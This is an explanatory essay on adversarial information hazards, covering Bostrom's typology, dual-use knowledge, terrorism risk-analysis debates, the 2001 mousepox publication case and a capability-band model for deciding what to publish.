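# Adversarial information hazards: judging and handling knowledge that others could use to do harm

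## What an adversarial information hazard is

An adversarial information hazard is the risk that true information will help someone who intends harm to carry it out. For example, a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owner comes home has a better chance than one who has to guess. These facts are dangerous only because of what the burglar can do with them. The stakes are far higher when the information is the design of a weapon, the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software. The scientist, editor, engineer or official who holds such information has to judge whether to share it, with whom, and in how much detail.

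In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people, using the burglar as an example. Much of the subject's vocabulary and some of its confusion come from that paper.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* already used this wording in its abstract.

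He limits the term to true information because many of the ways falsehoods hurt people are obvious. For example, a patient who wrongly believes a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. He also leaves out orders. A dictator who commands an invasion does great damage by speaking, but through the command rather than any fact the soldiers learn.

Information can be a hazard before it spreads, even while a design is still locked in a safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in an explainer on the concept. Because a hazard is a risk of harm, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group offers a weaker label, "potential information hazard", so that people do not apply the stronger one to, say, all of biology. This restraint is sensible because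 almost any fact might hurt someone somehow, and a label that fits every fact would not help anyone decide how to handle a particular one.

The definition also covers two ways information can lead to harm. Some information hurts people directly, like a letter telling a dying mother that her son has been killed in a war. Other information, like the burglar's, does harm only when someone acts on it. Adversarial hazards are all of this second, enabling kind, though careless people can also cause harm with such information.

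Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. In many cases, Bostrom thinks, the best response is none at all. The benefits of information may so far exceed its costs that a society which has counted every hazard still spends too little on finding things out and passing them on, and ignorance has dangers of its own, often greater ones. Where some response is due, it need not be a ban; a funder can simply put less money into certain lines of discovery. He closes by sketching two attitudes. One would bring outsiders in to help decide which fields of knowledge deserve support, and the other would hold to an almost unlimited freedom of inquiry. He does not choose between them. (He does remark that perhaps the strongest reason for holding firm is itself an information hazard: norms of truth-telling are fragile, and convenient exceptions could wear them down.)

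### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways, by how the information is transferred and by the kind of harm that results, and the same case can fit both classifications. Three of his six types of transfer matter most for deliberate misuse.

A *data hazard* is danger from specific details. The blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is an example.

An *idea hazard* is danger from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may have been all the guidance a capable enough group of physicists needed, since they could work out the rest. Even a demonstration without any explanation helps imitators, because it shows them that the effort can succeed.

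An *attention hazard* is danger from pointing at something already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for a good one, and defenders who talk constantly about one kind of attack shorten the search. Bostrom's example is a public debate centred on viral weapons, which might persuade an adversary to look there rather than among conventional explosives or chemicals. The better defenders become at finding their own worst weakness, the more an attacker can learn from their conclusions. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it.

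An editor who removes the measurements from a manuscript reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Someone who answers a concern by saying "it's all on the internet anyway" may have addressed the data and idea hazards, but not the attention hazard.

The other three ways information can spread are less relevant to misuse. In a template hazard, people imitate a bad role model. In a signalling hazard, serious scholars avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. In an evocation hazard, a vivid description stirs up a state of mind that dry prose would not.

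### Six classes of harm

When Bostrom sorts information hazards by effect, he lists six classes. A common summary wrongly says that he divides all information hazards into adversarial ones, in which a bad actor uses information on purpose, and unintended ones, in which the person who learns something comes to harm. The examples in the table below are his, and the last column describes how each class relates to malice.

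| Class by effect | Example | Does anyone need to mean harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | A burglar learns when the owner will be home | In some cases only |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Sellers of used cars know more than buyers, and owners of good cars stop selling | No |
| Risks of irrationality and error | A good quiz score feeds a vain person's conceit | No |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | A relative gives away the result of a football match | No |
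| Risks from information technology systems | Corrupted software disrupts a financial system | No, but an attacker may be the cause |
| Risks from development | Research in physics leads to nuclear weapons | No, but the worst uses may be deliberate |

Malice occurs in at least three of these classes but defines none of them. The summary is also wrong about the unintended cases. In the used-car market, the harm extends beyond the person with the extra knowledge. Honest sellers cannot get a fair price for a good car, and buyers lose the chance to buy one.

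### Adversarial risks, with and without malice

Even the class that Bostrom calls "adversarial risks" includes harm from competitors who wish nobody ill. The general type in his table is *competitiveness hazard*, the risk that a competitor obtains information, grows stronger and so weakens our position. The other four types are listed under it, and *Types of information hazards*, a one-page list of his definitions, follows the same order. Bostrom's example of plain competition is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more.

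The burglar is an example of an *enemy hazard*, in which an enemy or potential enemy obtains information and becomes a greater threat. Armies use camouflage and counter-intelligence to fight this hazard, but they also create it through their own research. If a country develops a weapon, a rival may copy it by stealing the blueprints or watching it in use, then use it against that country in the next war. A country may therefore have reason not to develop a weapon. For example, the United States relies unusually heavily on electronics, so its adversaries would gain more than it would from an effective weapon against electronics.

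Bostrom extends the argument to weapons that would favour neither side. He supposes that a leading power can stay only about one generation of weapons ahead of everyone else because its secrets leak. If it introduces new generations faster, older ones leak faster too, so its lead stays the same and both sides sooner reach a level where wars are more destructive. A power that is already far ahead might then be safer if it slowed down. Bostrom offers no measurements of how fast secrets leak.

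*Intellectual property hazard* is the risk that another firm will obtain a company's methods, for instance by taking its products apart or hiring away its staff. The other firm typically wants the sales and need not intend the loss this causes the company.

In a *commitment hazard*, a person's own knowledge puts them at a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver cannot judge the last safe moment to turn away, so an opponent who would rather lose than crash has to yield. Without the blindfold, the driver's threat to keep going is less believable. The extra information weakens the driver's position even though nobody has misused it.

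A *knowing-too-much hazard* also concerns one's own knowledge, which makes one a target. When Stalin's second wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate. A court later sentenced both to death in a case that the authorities presented as unrelated. The killers targeted the doctors because of what they knew, but did not need that information to kill them.

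Blackmail can involve two of these hazards at once. The blackmailer holds damaging facts and deliberately exploits them, much as the burglar does. But the victim cannot be made to pay until they learn of the threat, and Bostrom focuses on the victim's knowledge of it.

### Development hazard and the narrower term

Some of the gravest misuse falls outside the adversarial class. Bostrom uses *development hazard* for the risk that progress in some field gives people new powers with bad consequences, regardless of existing rivalries. If a new technology threatens us because it would strengthen a particular enemy or rival, he calls the risk an enemy or competitiveness hazard. If the technology could easily cause a severe accident, or would lend itself to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups and states, he calls it a development hazard. He admits that the border is "somewhat vague" and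 that one technology may pose both kinds of risk.

The sorting oddly puts knowledge that would let any of thousands of strangers build a terrible weapon in the same class as another of his examples, the overpopulation that might follow from lower infant mortality. It puts the burglar in a different class, although the burglar has more in common with the strangers because both use what they learn to hurt people.

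An *adversarial information hazard* is an information hazard in which someone who means harm deliberately uses the information. This is narrower than Bostrom's adversarial risks because it excludes the better-informed job applicant, the copying firm, the driver without a blindfold and the doctors who knew too much. It includes the malicious part of development hazard, since the attacker can be a known enemy or a stranger. If nobody intends the harm, the hazard is *accidental*.

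The line between intended and accidental harm is not always clear. In *Can knowledge hurt you*, the script of an educational video, Liu and Writer recount that in the 1990s an anonymous author posted online a simpler way to make the drug fentanyl, and that illegal laboratories used it to produce far more of the drug. The makers presumably wanted money, not deaths. Still, they used the information on purpose, in a trade whose dangers were well known, so "accident" is a poor word for the harm that followed.

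Whose harm counts depends on one's point of view. Police who learn where a fugitive is hiding can harm him by arresting him. Bostrom would not class that possibility as a risk, since it is sometimes right to harm, but he grants that the fugitive still faces an information hazard. He also imagines a modern Stalin whose security service searches citizens' old emails for signs of disloyalty. The officers would no doubt say they were catching criminals. Calling the email archive an adversarial information hazard requires first judging that the officers are the ones doing wrong, and the need for such a moral judgement is easy to miss in clearer cases.

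### Dual-use knowledge

Most information that raises these worries also does good. Knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called *dual-use knowledge*. For example, the time a family comes home is useful both to a burglar and to the neighbour who feeds the cat. The World Health Organization draws the same contrast between "beneficial and harmful purposes" for research in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

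*Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces the term "dual use" back to at least 1993, when it appeared in a discussion of products with legitimate applications that also help in making weapons of mass destruction. In arms control, it came to mean civilian technology with military uses. Some later writers treated the civilian purpose as good and the military one as bad. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object that the label only describes possible uses, so it cannot settle whether a given use is right. For example, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the military use of a quantum brain scanner to assess soldiers for damage from explosions. *Misuse* is therefore a more helpful word for the harmful side. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* applies it to any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military,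 which is still broader than deliberate harm.

Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes a dual-use problem as a choice about whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or spread it more widely. People must be able to use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways, and the risk of undesirable use must be serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The decision may fall to a scientist, a journal editor or a government, and it may concern a single experiment or a general rule on censorship. On this account, most knowledge with both good and bad uses poses no dual-use problem, because the risk of misuse is too small to put the decision in doubt.

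No one can write a list that separates dangerous knowledge from the rest. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's definition to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and found no "bright lines" around a set of facts useful only for harm. A malicious actor may be able to use a discovery that looks benign, and one that looks dangerous may do good by alerting people to a threat. How hazardous a fact is depends partly on who might use it, so an expert cannot fully judge the hazard by studying the fact alone.

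### Two meanings of "infohazard"

People online often shorten "information hazard" to "infohazard". Some use the short form to mean information that harms the person who knows it, such as a spoiler, while others use it to mean information that lets its holder harm other people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear. He contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An average person might profit from knowing the secret, if only by selling it, while society as a whole would prefer that nobody knew. He settled on "exfohazard" for such information. The distinction matters because people who dread spoilers will help to avoid them, whereas people who stand to gain from a dangerous secret have no such reason to avoid learning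 it.

Two years earlier, Georgia Ray (2020) had proposed the opposite in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*. She suggested keeping Bostrom's broad meaning for "infohazard" and calling information that harms the person who knows it a "cognitohazard". One reader made a similar case in reply to Yudkowsky, pointing out that people in biodefence already used the broad sense. Convergence Analysis also considers it a misunderstanding to limit the term to information that harms the knower. The broad sense is better supported, since Bostrom's definition plainly includes both kinds of harm, but a reader who sees "infohazard" on a forum still has to check which sense the writer means.

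William Bradshaw (2020), in *Information hazards*, counted about thirty categories in Bostrom's paper and observed that everyone who looks into the subject seems to end up with their own typology. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered one in a 2020 lecture that Liu and Writer summarise. He separated information that inherently harms the person who knows it, information that harms by spoiling a valued state of mind, and "external" information hazards, which allow someone to cause harm more generally. Liu and Writer equate the external kind with Yudkowsky's exfohazards. This kind includes harm through incompetence as well as malice. A paper is an exfohazard if either a careless laboratory or a terrorist cell could do harm with it, but only the risk from the terrorists makes it an adversarial information hazard.

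## How deliberate misuse differs from accidental harm

A careless laboratory and a terrorist cell could do the same damage with the same scientific paper, but a precaution that stops one may do little to stop the other. Unlike a laboratory that causes an accident, an attacker chooses where to strike and can use information to choose better.

### What intent changes

Suppose a town is exposed to ten kinds of disaster, with harms of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If an accident sets off one of the ten at random, the average harm is 5.5. An attacker who knows the sizes and can cause any of the disasters will pick the one of size 10.

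Now suppose the town closes off the worst route. An accident that would have struck there does no harm, so the average harm from an accident falls to 4.5. The attacker moves to the next worst route and does harm of size 9. Closing the route removes 18% of the expected harm from accidents but only 10% of the harm from an attack.

Few attackers know at the start how much harm each of the ten routes would do. An attacker who picks one at random causes harm of 5.5 on average. Investigating two routes and using the more harmful one raises the average to about 7.3, and investigating three raises it to 8.25. An article that names the worst route lets the attacker cause harm of 10 without investigating any. The article does not make an accident on that route more likely, and it makes one less likely if people read it and take care.

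Attackers also adapt to defences, and they can wait for a better chance of success. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only on a day when the chance of success reaches a chosen threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. The timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on the state of the defences, so it may strike on a day when they are strong.

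Attackers have reason to hide their plans, skills and discoveries, so past incidents can be a poor guide to the next one. They may also need to succeed only once. If defenders stop nine in ten attempts, and each attempt is independent, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The risk of an accident also grows with repeated chances, but the people who learn from a near miss usually want to prevent the next accident, while an attacker can also learn from a failed attack.

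### The value of information, alone and against an opponent

For a person making a decision alone, free information never lowers the expected value of the decision. Let *a* be an action, *s* the true state of the world, *u* the value of the result and *m* a message the person might receive. Then:

max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] ≤ E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) given *m*]]

On the left, the person picks the action that is best on average, while on the right they read the message first and then pick the best action given what it says. The right side cannot be smaller, because someone who has read the message can still ignore it and take the action on the left. The statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good each proved a version of this result. The two sides are equal when no message would change the choice. Brown and Cox point out that information that would not change the choice has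 no value for the decision, even if it makes forecasts more accurate.

The result assumes that obtaining the message takes no money or effort, that the person interprets it correctly and that knowing it is not itself unpleasant. It also assumes that nobody else changes what they do because the person knows. A parent looking for a ball behind one of two doors, with time to open only one, has a 1/2 chance of finding it. If someone tells the parent which door it is behind, the chance rises to 1, and nobody is worse off.

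A fact that would be harmless without an opponent can become dangerous when there is one. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, and a burglar can try one. The burglar gets in if the guard is at the other door. If the guard chooses by tossing a coin and keeps the result secret, the burglar succeeds half the time whichever door they try. A burglar who learns where the guard is standing will go to the other door, so the guard's chance of stopping the burglary falls from 1/2 to 0.

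This is a *zero-sum* conflict, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The burglar can act on extra information or ignore it, so it can never help the guard and may hurt. If the danger were a gust of wind that blew open one door at random, a leak of the guard's position would make no difference. If the guard finds out about the leak in time, another secret coin toss brings the burglar's chance back down to 1/2.

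Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 National Academies review, assumes that attackers try to maximise roughly what defenders try to minimise, and cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. It adds that if terrorists have some other aim, defenders who want to minimise deaths will do better than the model predicts. For example, a criminal who wants money may choose the most profitable method even if others would do more harm.

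A failed attack can also hurt both sides, so a defender can gain by telling a potential attacker the truth. A burglar who learns that a house has a good alarm may stay away, which spares the burglar an arrest and the owner a broken window.

In other conflicts, each side benefits from some uncertainty. A nuclear power could hardly convince anyone that it would start an all-out war over a limited dispute. It could more believably threaten a conventional skirmish that might escalate. Bostrom observes that such a threat depends on doubt about how leaders would behave in a crisis, so information that removed the doubt would weaken the threat.

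### The dispute over risk assessment

Engineers developed *probabilistic risk assessment* for systems such as nuclear reactors. A common form uses an event tree, which starts from an initial event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Analysts estimate the probability of each branch and use these estimates to calculate how likely each outcome is. The method suits terrorism only if analysts can treat an attacker's choice as one more uncertain branch.

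In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents, using probabilities that experts supplied for the terrorists' decisions. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council rejected this part of the assessment. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should start with what the terrorists want and can see, and work out what they would do. The committee also found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

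One alternative the committee proposed has three steps. The defender chooses investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging option left, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender looks for the investments that make the attacker's best option least harmful.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the standard method, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the loss if it does. In their view, a probability is always a degree of belief based on what the analyst knows. Analysts can therefore estimate probabilities from present defences and present knowledge of the terrorists, then revise them when defences change. They saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards.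 They conceded that it is hard to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, and suggested showing decision-makers the old and revised estimates side by side.

They also argued that refusing to use numbers has its own dangers. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of its authors, had meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood something much lower. The chances his co-authors had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

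Brown and Cox replied with a series of invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The third attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. An attacker who instead trusts the experts to know which attack works best will choose the top one because they ranked it first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

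Secrecy does not remove the problem. In a second case, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Success kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts deaths from either to 200,000. Standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, and so recommends heavy protection against it. But if the attacker can first find out whether B will work, and turns to A if it will not, light protection against both plans saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B.

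The same figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out first | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend *robust* decisions, which limit the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might know. Light protection is the robust choice here because it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker learns everything.

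They also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because an attacker who finds that neither will work does not attack, which happens 28% of the time. They are right about the number of attacks, but not about the number of deaths in their own example. Research prevents only attacks that would have failed, and it leads the attacker to choose plans that will succeed. With the best defence in each row, expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000 once the attacker can do useful research. A better-informed attacker helps the defender only if failed attacks would do enough harm, or if the attacker learns that the defences are strong.

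In a third case, the attacker hides a fact that would reverse the defender's conclusion. In the defender's records, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The hidden fact is that the attackers used elite teams for most A attacks and ordinary recruits for nearly all B attacks. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, while ordinary recruits succeeded in 5% of A attacks and 10% of B attacks. Type B was easier for both groups, and the new defences push attackers towards it.

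Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge that only the terrorists have.

Ezell and colleagues are right that probability theory can account for an adversary. The committee itself said that no other theory of uncertainty was needed, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. But the critics are more convincing about practice. An estimate made under one set of defences does not show what an attacker will do under another, and revising it after the money is spent comes too late to guide the spending. For someone deciding whether to publish, the question is therefore what an attacker would do after reading the paper, which cannot be answered by counting past attackers who used similar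 knowledge.

### The mousepox experiment

In January 2001, Australian researchers Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues reported that they had made a virus deadlier than they intended. They had altered mousepox to make a contraceptive vaccine for controlling mice, but the altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Nowak reported in *Killer virus* (New Scientist) that the virus does not affect humans but is closely related to smallpox. The fear was that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the human vaccine.

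According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the team's proposal had gone to an institutional biosafety committee and a national advisory committee. The researchers had raised the possibility of a virus that would kill the mice, but thought it unlikely.

Jackson and his colleagues consulted Australia's defence ministry before they published. In Haaretz's *Fear* (2001), Jackson explained that they wanted the public to know that such technology existed and other scientists to be careful, because making a dangerous organism was not difficult. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government reasoned similarly that another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen, and that a warning could stop them.

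Supporters also saw a benefit in the paper's evidence that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which gave researchers a reason to look for drugs. In 2003 Mark Buller's group in St Louis made a similar mousepox virus that defeated the vaccine, and found two combinations of treatments that protected mice, as CIDRAP News' *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003) reported. This supports the case for publication, though the treatments were shown to work only in mice and the group also repeated the dangerous result.

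Opponents replied that information about how to make smallpox more dangerous posed only a threat to society. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, accepted that scientists should understand the full potential of their discoveries, but said that telling them also brought the possibilities to "the attention of the unscrupulous". Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that genetic engineering could overcome any vaccine. If experts in weapons programmes already believed this, they learned little from the paper, though less expert readers may have learned more.

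The publicity widened that readership. Ramshaw had mentioned the paper in an interview about something else, and New Scientist prepared an article to coincide with publication. Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Media interest revived after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn. A warning in a specialist journal alone would have reached many of the scientists who needed it and given much less help to anyone looking for harmful ideas.

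Another Australian group argued that the result was predictable and that the team should not have attempted the work. Predictability weakens the arguments both for and against publication, because a result that competent virologists could foresee is less useful as a warning to them or as help to a competent attacker. There were also stories of researchers who quietly destroyed their stocks after a similar surprise. If the stories are true, they suggest that other laboratories do get dangerous results by accident, and that some deal with them safely without publishing.

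Neither side can settle the matter by counting cases, because an accident that a warning prevents leaves no record, and an attacker who learns something useful has good reason to keep quiet. A calculation can at least show what the two sides disagree about.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without the paper there is a 2% chance over the next decade that some laboratory will unknowingly make and release a dangerous virus of this kind. Suppose such an accident would kill 10,000 people, and that the paper's warning would halve its probability. Publication would then prevent 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that a successful attack would kill a million people, because an attacker would choose the virus and the place to do the most damage. Publication would cause more expected deaths than it prevents if it raised the probability of such an attack by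 more than 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The answer depends heavily on the relative size of the two harms. If an accidental release would also kill a million people, the warning saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and publication is worthwhile unless it raises the probability of an attack by more than one percentage point. With a contagious virus, a careless release can cause as large an outbreak as an attack. Any treatments developed because of the paper also count in favour of publishing it.

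Lewis and colleagues give the hazard heavy weight in this case because the worst outcome is a catastrophe for civilisation and the insight would be a large part of what a motivated attacker needed. "Raising the alarm" may therefore need a stronger justification. Their caution is reasonable, but it does not show that publication was wrong. That depends on how likely other laboratories were to repeat the mistake, which neither side measured. It also depends on the legitimate uses, of which *Dual-use decision making* mentions the control of rodent plagues and a better understanding of poxviruses.

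### Different remedies

A warning is a natural remedy for accidents because it works on people who want to avoid harm. Another remedy is to change the technology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on the publication of AI research, notes that unintended harm comes from a deficiency in the technology itself, which researchers can fix before or after publication. For example, if a text generator tends to produce obscenities, its developers can delay release until they have solved the problem.

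In deliberate misuse, the technology may be working perfectly. An attacker can remove a safeguard that a careful user would leave in place, and may use a warning as a guide. Defenders therefore have to deny attackers the details, materials or tools they need, detect their preparations, and limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Because attackers respond to these measures, defenders have to test them against someone trying to get round them. The National Academies committee noted that TOPOFF 3, then the most comprehensive American terrorism exercise, rehearsed the response to scripted attacks. It recommended *red teaming*, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. A red team's list of weaknesses could help a real attacker, whereas accident investigators can usually share their findings widely.

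Remedies for deliberate misuse can conflict with remedies for accidental harm. Lewis and colleagues warn that withholding information raises the risk of accidental misuse by well-meaning people. If the Australian team had kept its result secret, it would have kept the idea from attackers but also left other laboratories without the warning.

Some measures help against both accidents and deliberate misuse. A drug that treats an altered virus works whether the virus escaped or someone released it. Brown and Cox make a similar case for power grids. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States began by accident, but saboteurs might cause a similar one. A grid that keeps working when parts of it fail, or recovers quickly, reduces the harm from both accidents and attacks, and its operators do not need to estimate the probability of an attack first.

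### Recklessness, negligence and copying

Some people use dangerous knowledge badly without wanting to harm anyone. A negligent person fails to take proper care, perhaps without seeing the risk, while a reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead. Since neither means harm, both cases count as accidental information hazards, but they call for different responses. A laboratory with poor safety habits may improve when someone explains the danger. One that already understands the danger and prefers to save money needs inspections, penalties or the loss of its licence.

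Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that people deciding what to publish assess users who might cause harm by accident much as they would assess attackers, by asking whether those users could apply the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. One of their examples is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student deliberately released, intending it to spread harmlessly between computers. It proved far more virulent than expected and caused damage.

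In the town with ten routes to harm, a reckless firm would choose the most profitable route. If profit were unrelated to harm, the damage would average 5.5, as it does for an accident. If the most profitable routes were also the most harmful, the firm would do nearly as much damage as an attacker and would have a similar reason to hide its activities from inspectors. The illegal laboratories that adopted a simpler recipe for fentanyl are close to this second case.

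Copying can be innocent or malicious. A malicious imitator may search little for ways to do harm and simply take a route that someone else has made prominent. How much publicity a route gets then matters more than how harmful it is. Lewis and colleagues give two examples in which attention alone, without a technical recipe, seems to have been enough to interest imitators. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva agreement of the 1920s, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful and developed its own. Much later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

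An innocent imitator may repeat a published experiment without the original team's precautions. Publishing the safety measures with the result would protect that person, but it might also help a malicious imitator survive the work.

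## Working out who could use the knowledge

Published safety precautions help a malicious imitator only if that person can do the experiment and does not already know them. A state laboratory knows them, and a lone amateur may never get far enough to need them. Anyone deciding what to publish therefore has to ask who might misuse it and what each would gain.

### Who might misuse it

A first list of possible users can include lone amateurs, criminals, organised groups, insiders and states. For each, the publisher asks what they want, what they can do and what they lack. The answers below are rough starting points that a publisher would correct for the knowledge in question.

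| Actor | What it may want | What it can often do | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Revenge, fame, a cause | Follow clear instructions, spend long hours | Training, money, anyone to check the work |
| Criminal | Money | Buy tools and services, repeat whatever pays | A reason to invest in anything slow or unprofitable |
| Organised group | Political or religious change | Pool money, property and members' skills | Specialists it can trust with the secret |
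| Insider | Revenge, money, a cause | Use existing training, materials and access | Privacy from colleagues |
| State | Military advantage, intelligence | Hire experts and build laboratories | Free exchange between experts who work in secret |

Analysts can rule out some actors early because the knowledge would not serve their aims. A gang that makes its money from extortion, for example, can profit from a flaw in a bank's software but has little use for a deadly virus.

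Access can matter as much as skill. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Tenants and employees already had an ordinary key, so the paper was more useful to them than to a stranger.

Insiders are easy to overlook because they resemble the people the knowledge is meant for and may not appear on a list of known terrorist organisations. For example, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial.

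The list also goes out of date. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous if the techniques needed to use it are about to get much cheaper. A publisher who cannot take a paper back should consider who could use it in ten years as well as who could use it today.

### The capability band

Publication most helps actors who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. This range of skill is the *capability band*, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

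A simple formula expresses the idea:

benefit to an actor = *a* × (1 − *d*)

Here *a* is the chance that the actor can apply the knowledge, and *d* is the chance that an actor able to apply it would have had it without the publication. To estimate *a*, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking whether the actor would read and understand the research, and how much of the information needed for an attack is in it. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector can show them how to avoid detection. The value of *d* depends on whether the actor could make the discovery alone or get it from another attacker.

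The first column of figures below shows the formula applied to an ordinary paper, using invented numbers. Of 100 trained groups, 60 could apply the knowledge, and 12 of those would have had it anyway, so 48 could use it only because it was published. Almost every state could apply it, but nine in ten of those would have had it already.

| Actor | Ordinary paper | Paper with a ready-made tool | Rare insight |
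|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Trained group | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| State | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

A ready-made tool extends the band downwards to include attackers with less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who break into computers with programs they could not have written. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the insight. Hardly any attacker would have had it anyway, so *d* falls to zero and the band extends upwards to include states.

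One publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps a different group of people. In AI research, a strong new idea helps skilled teams that had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people most, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. Leaving out the code therefore protects mainly against less skilled attackers, and perhaps only for a while, since publication often prompts other people to write tools.

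An easy mistake is to estimate *d* for all actors of a kind, including those who could never apply the knowledge. Suppose six groups in ten could apply a finding, and two of those six would have discovered it themselves. Publication helps the other four. The correct *d* is therefore two in six, which gives 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4. Using two in ten would give 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is too high.

Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude from *d* the chance that another research group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule, because otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would do so anyway. But when another group really is about to publish, excluding that chance overstates what an attacker gains from the first paper.

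The formula measures how much difference publication makes to each actor, not how dangerous that actor is. A state that scores 0.095 may still be a greater worry than a group that scores 0.48 if the state could do far more harm.

### Few skilled enemies or many unskilled ones

During the debate over AI text generators that began in 2019, some people argued that governments running disinformation campaigns could build such systems themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed this was possible but objected to judging the risk by the most capable wrongdoers alone, because many others had less talent and computing power.

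Lewis and colleagues base a policy on the same contrast. Defenders can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already. If they are many and unsophisticated, publicising even an easily discovered hazard can be risky, since many of them would never have discovered it alone.

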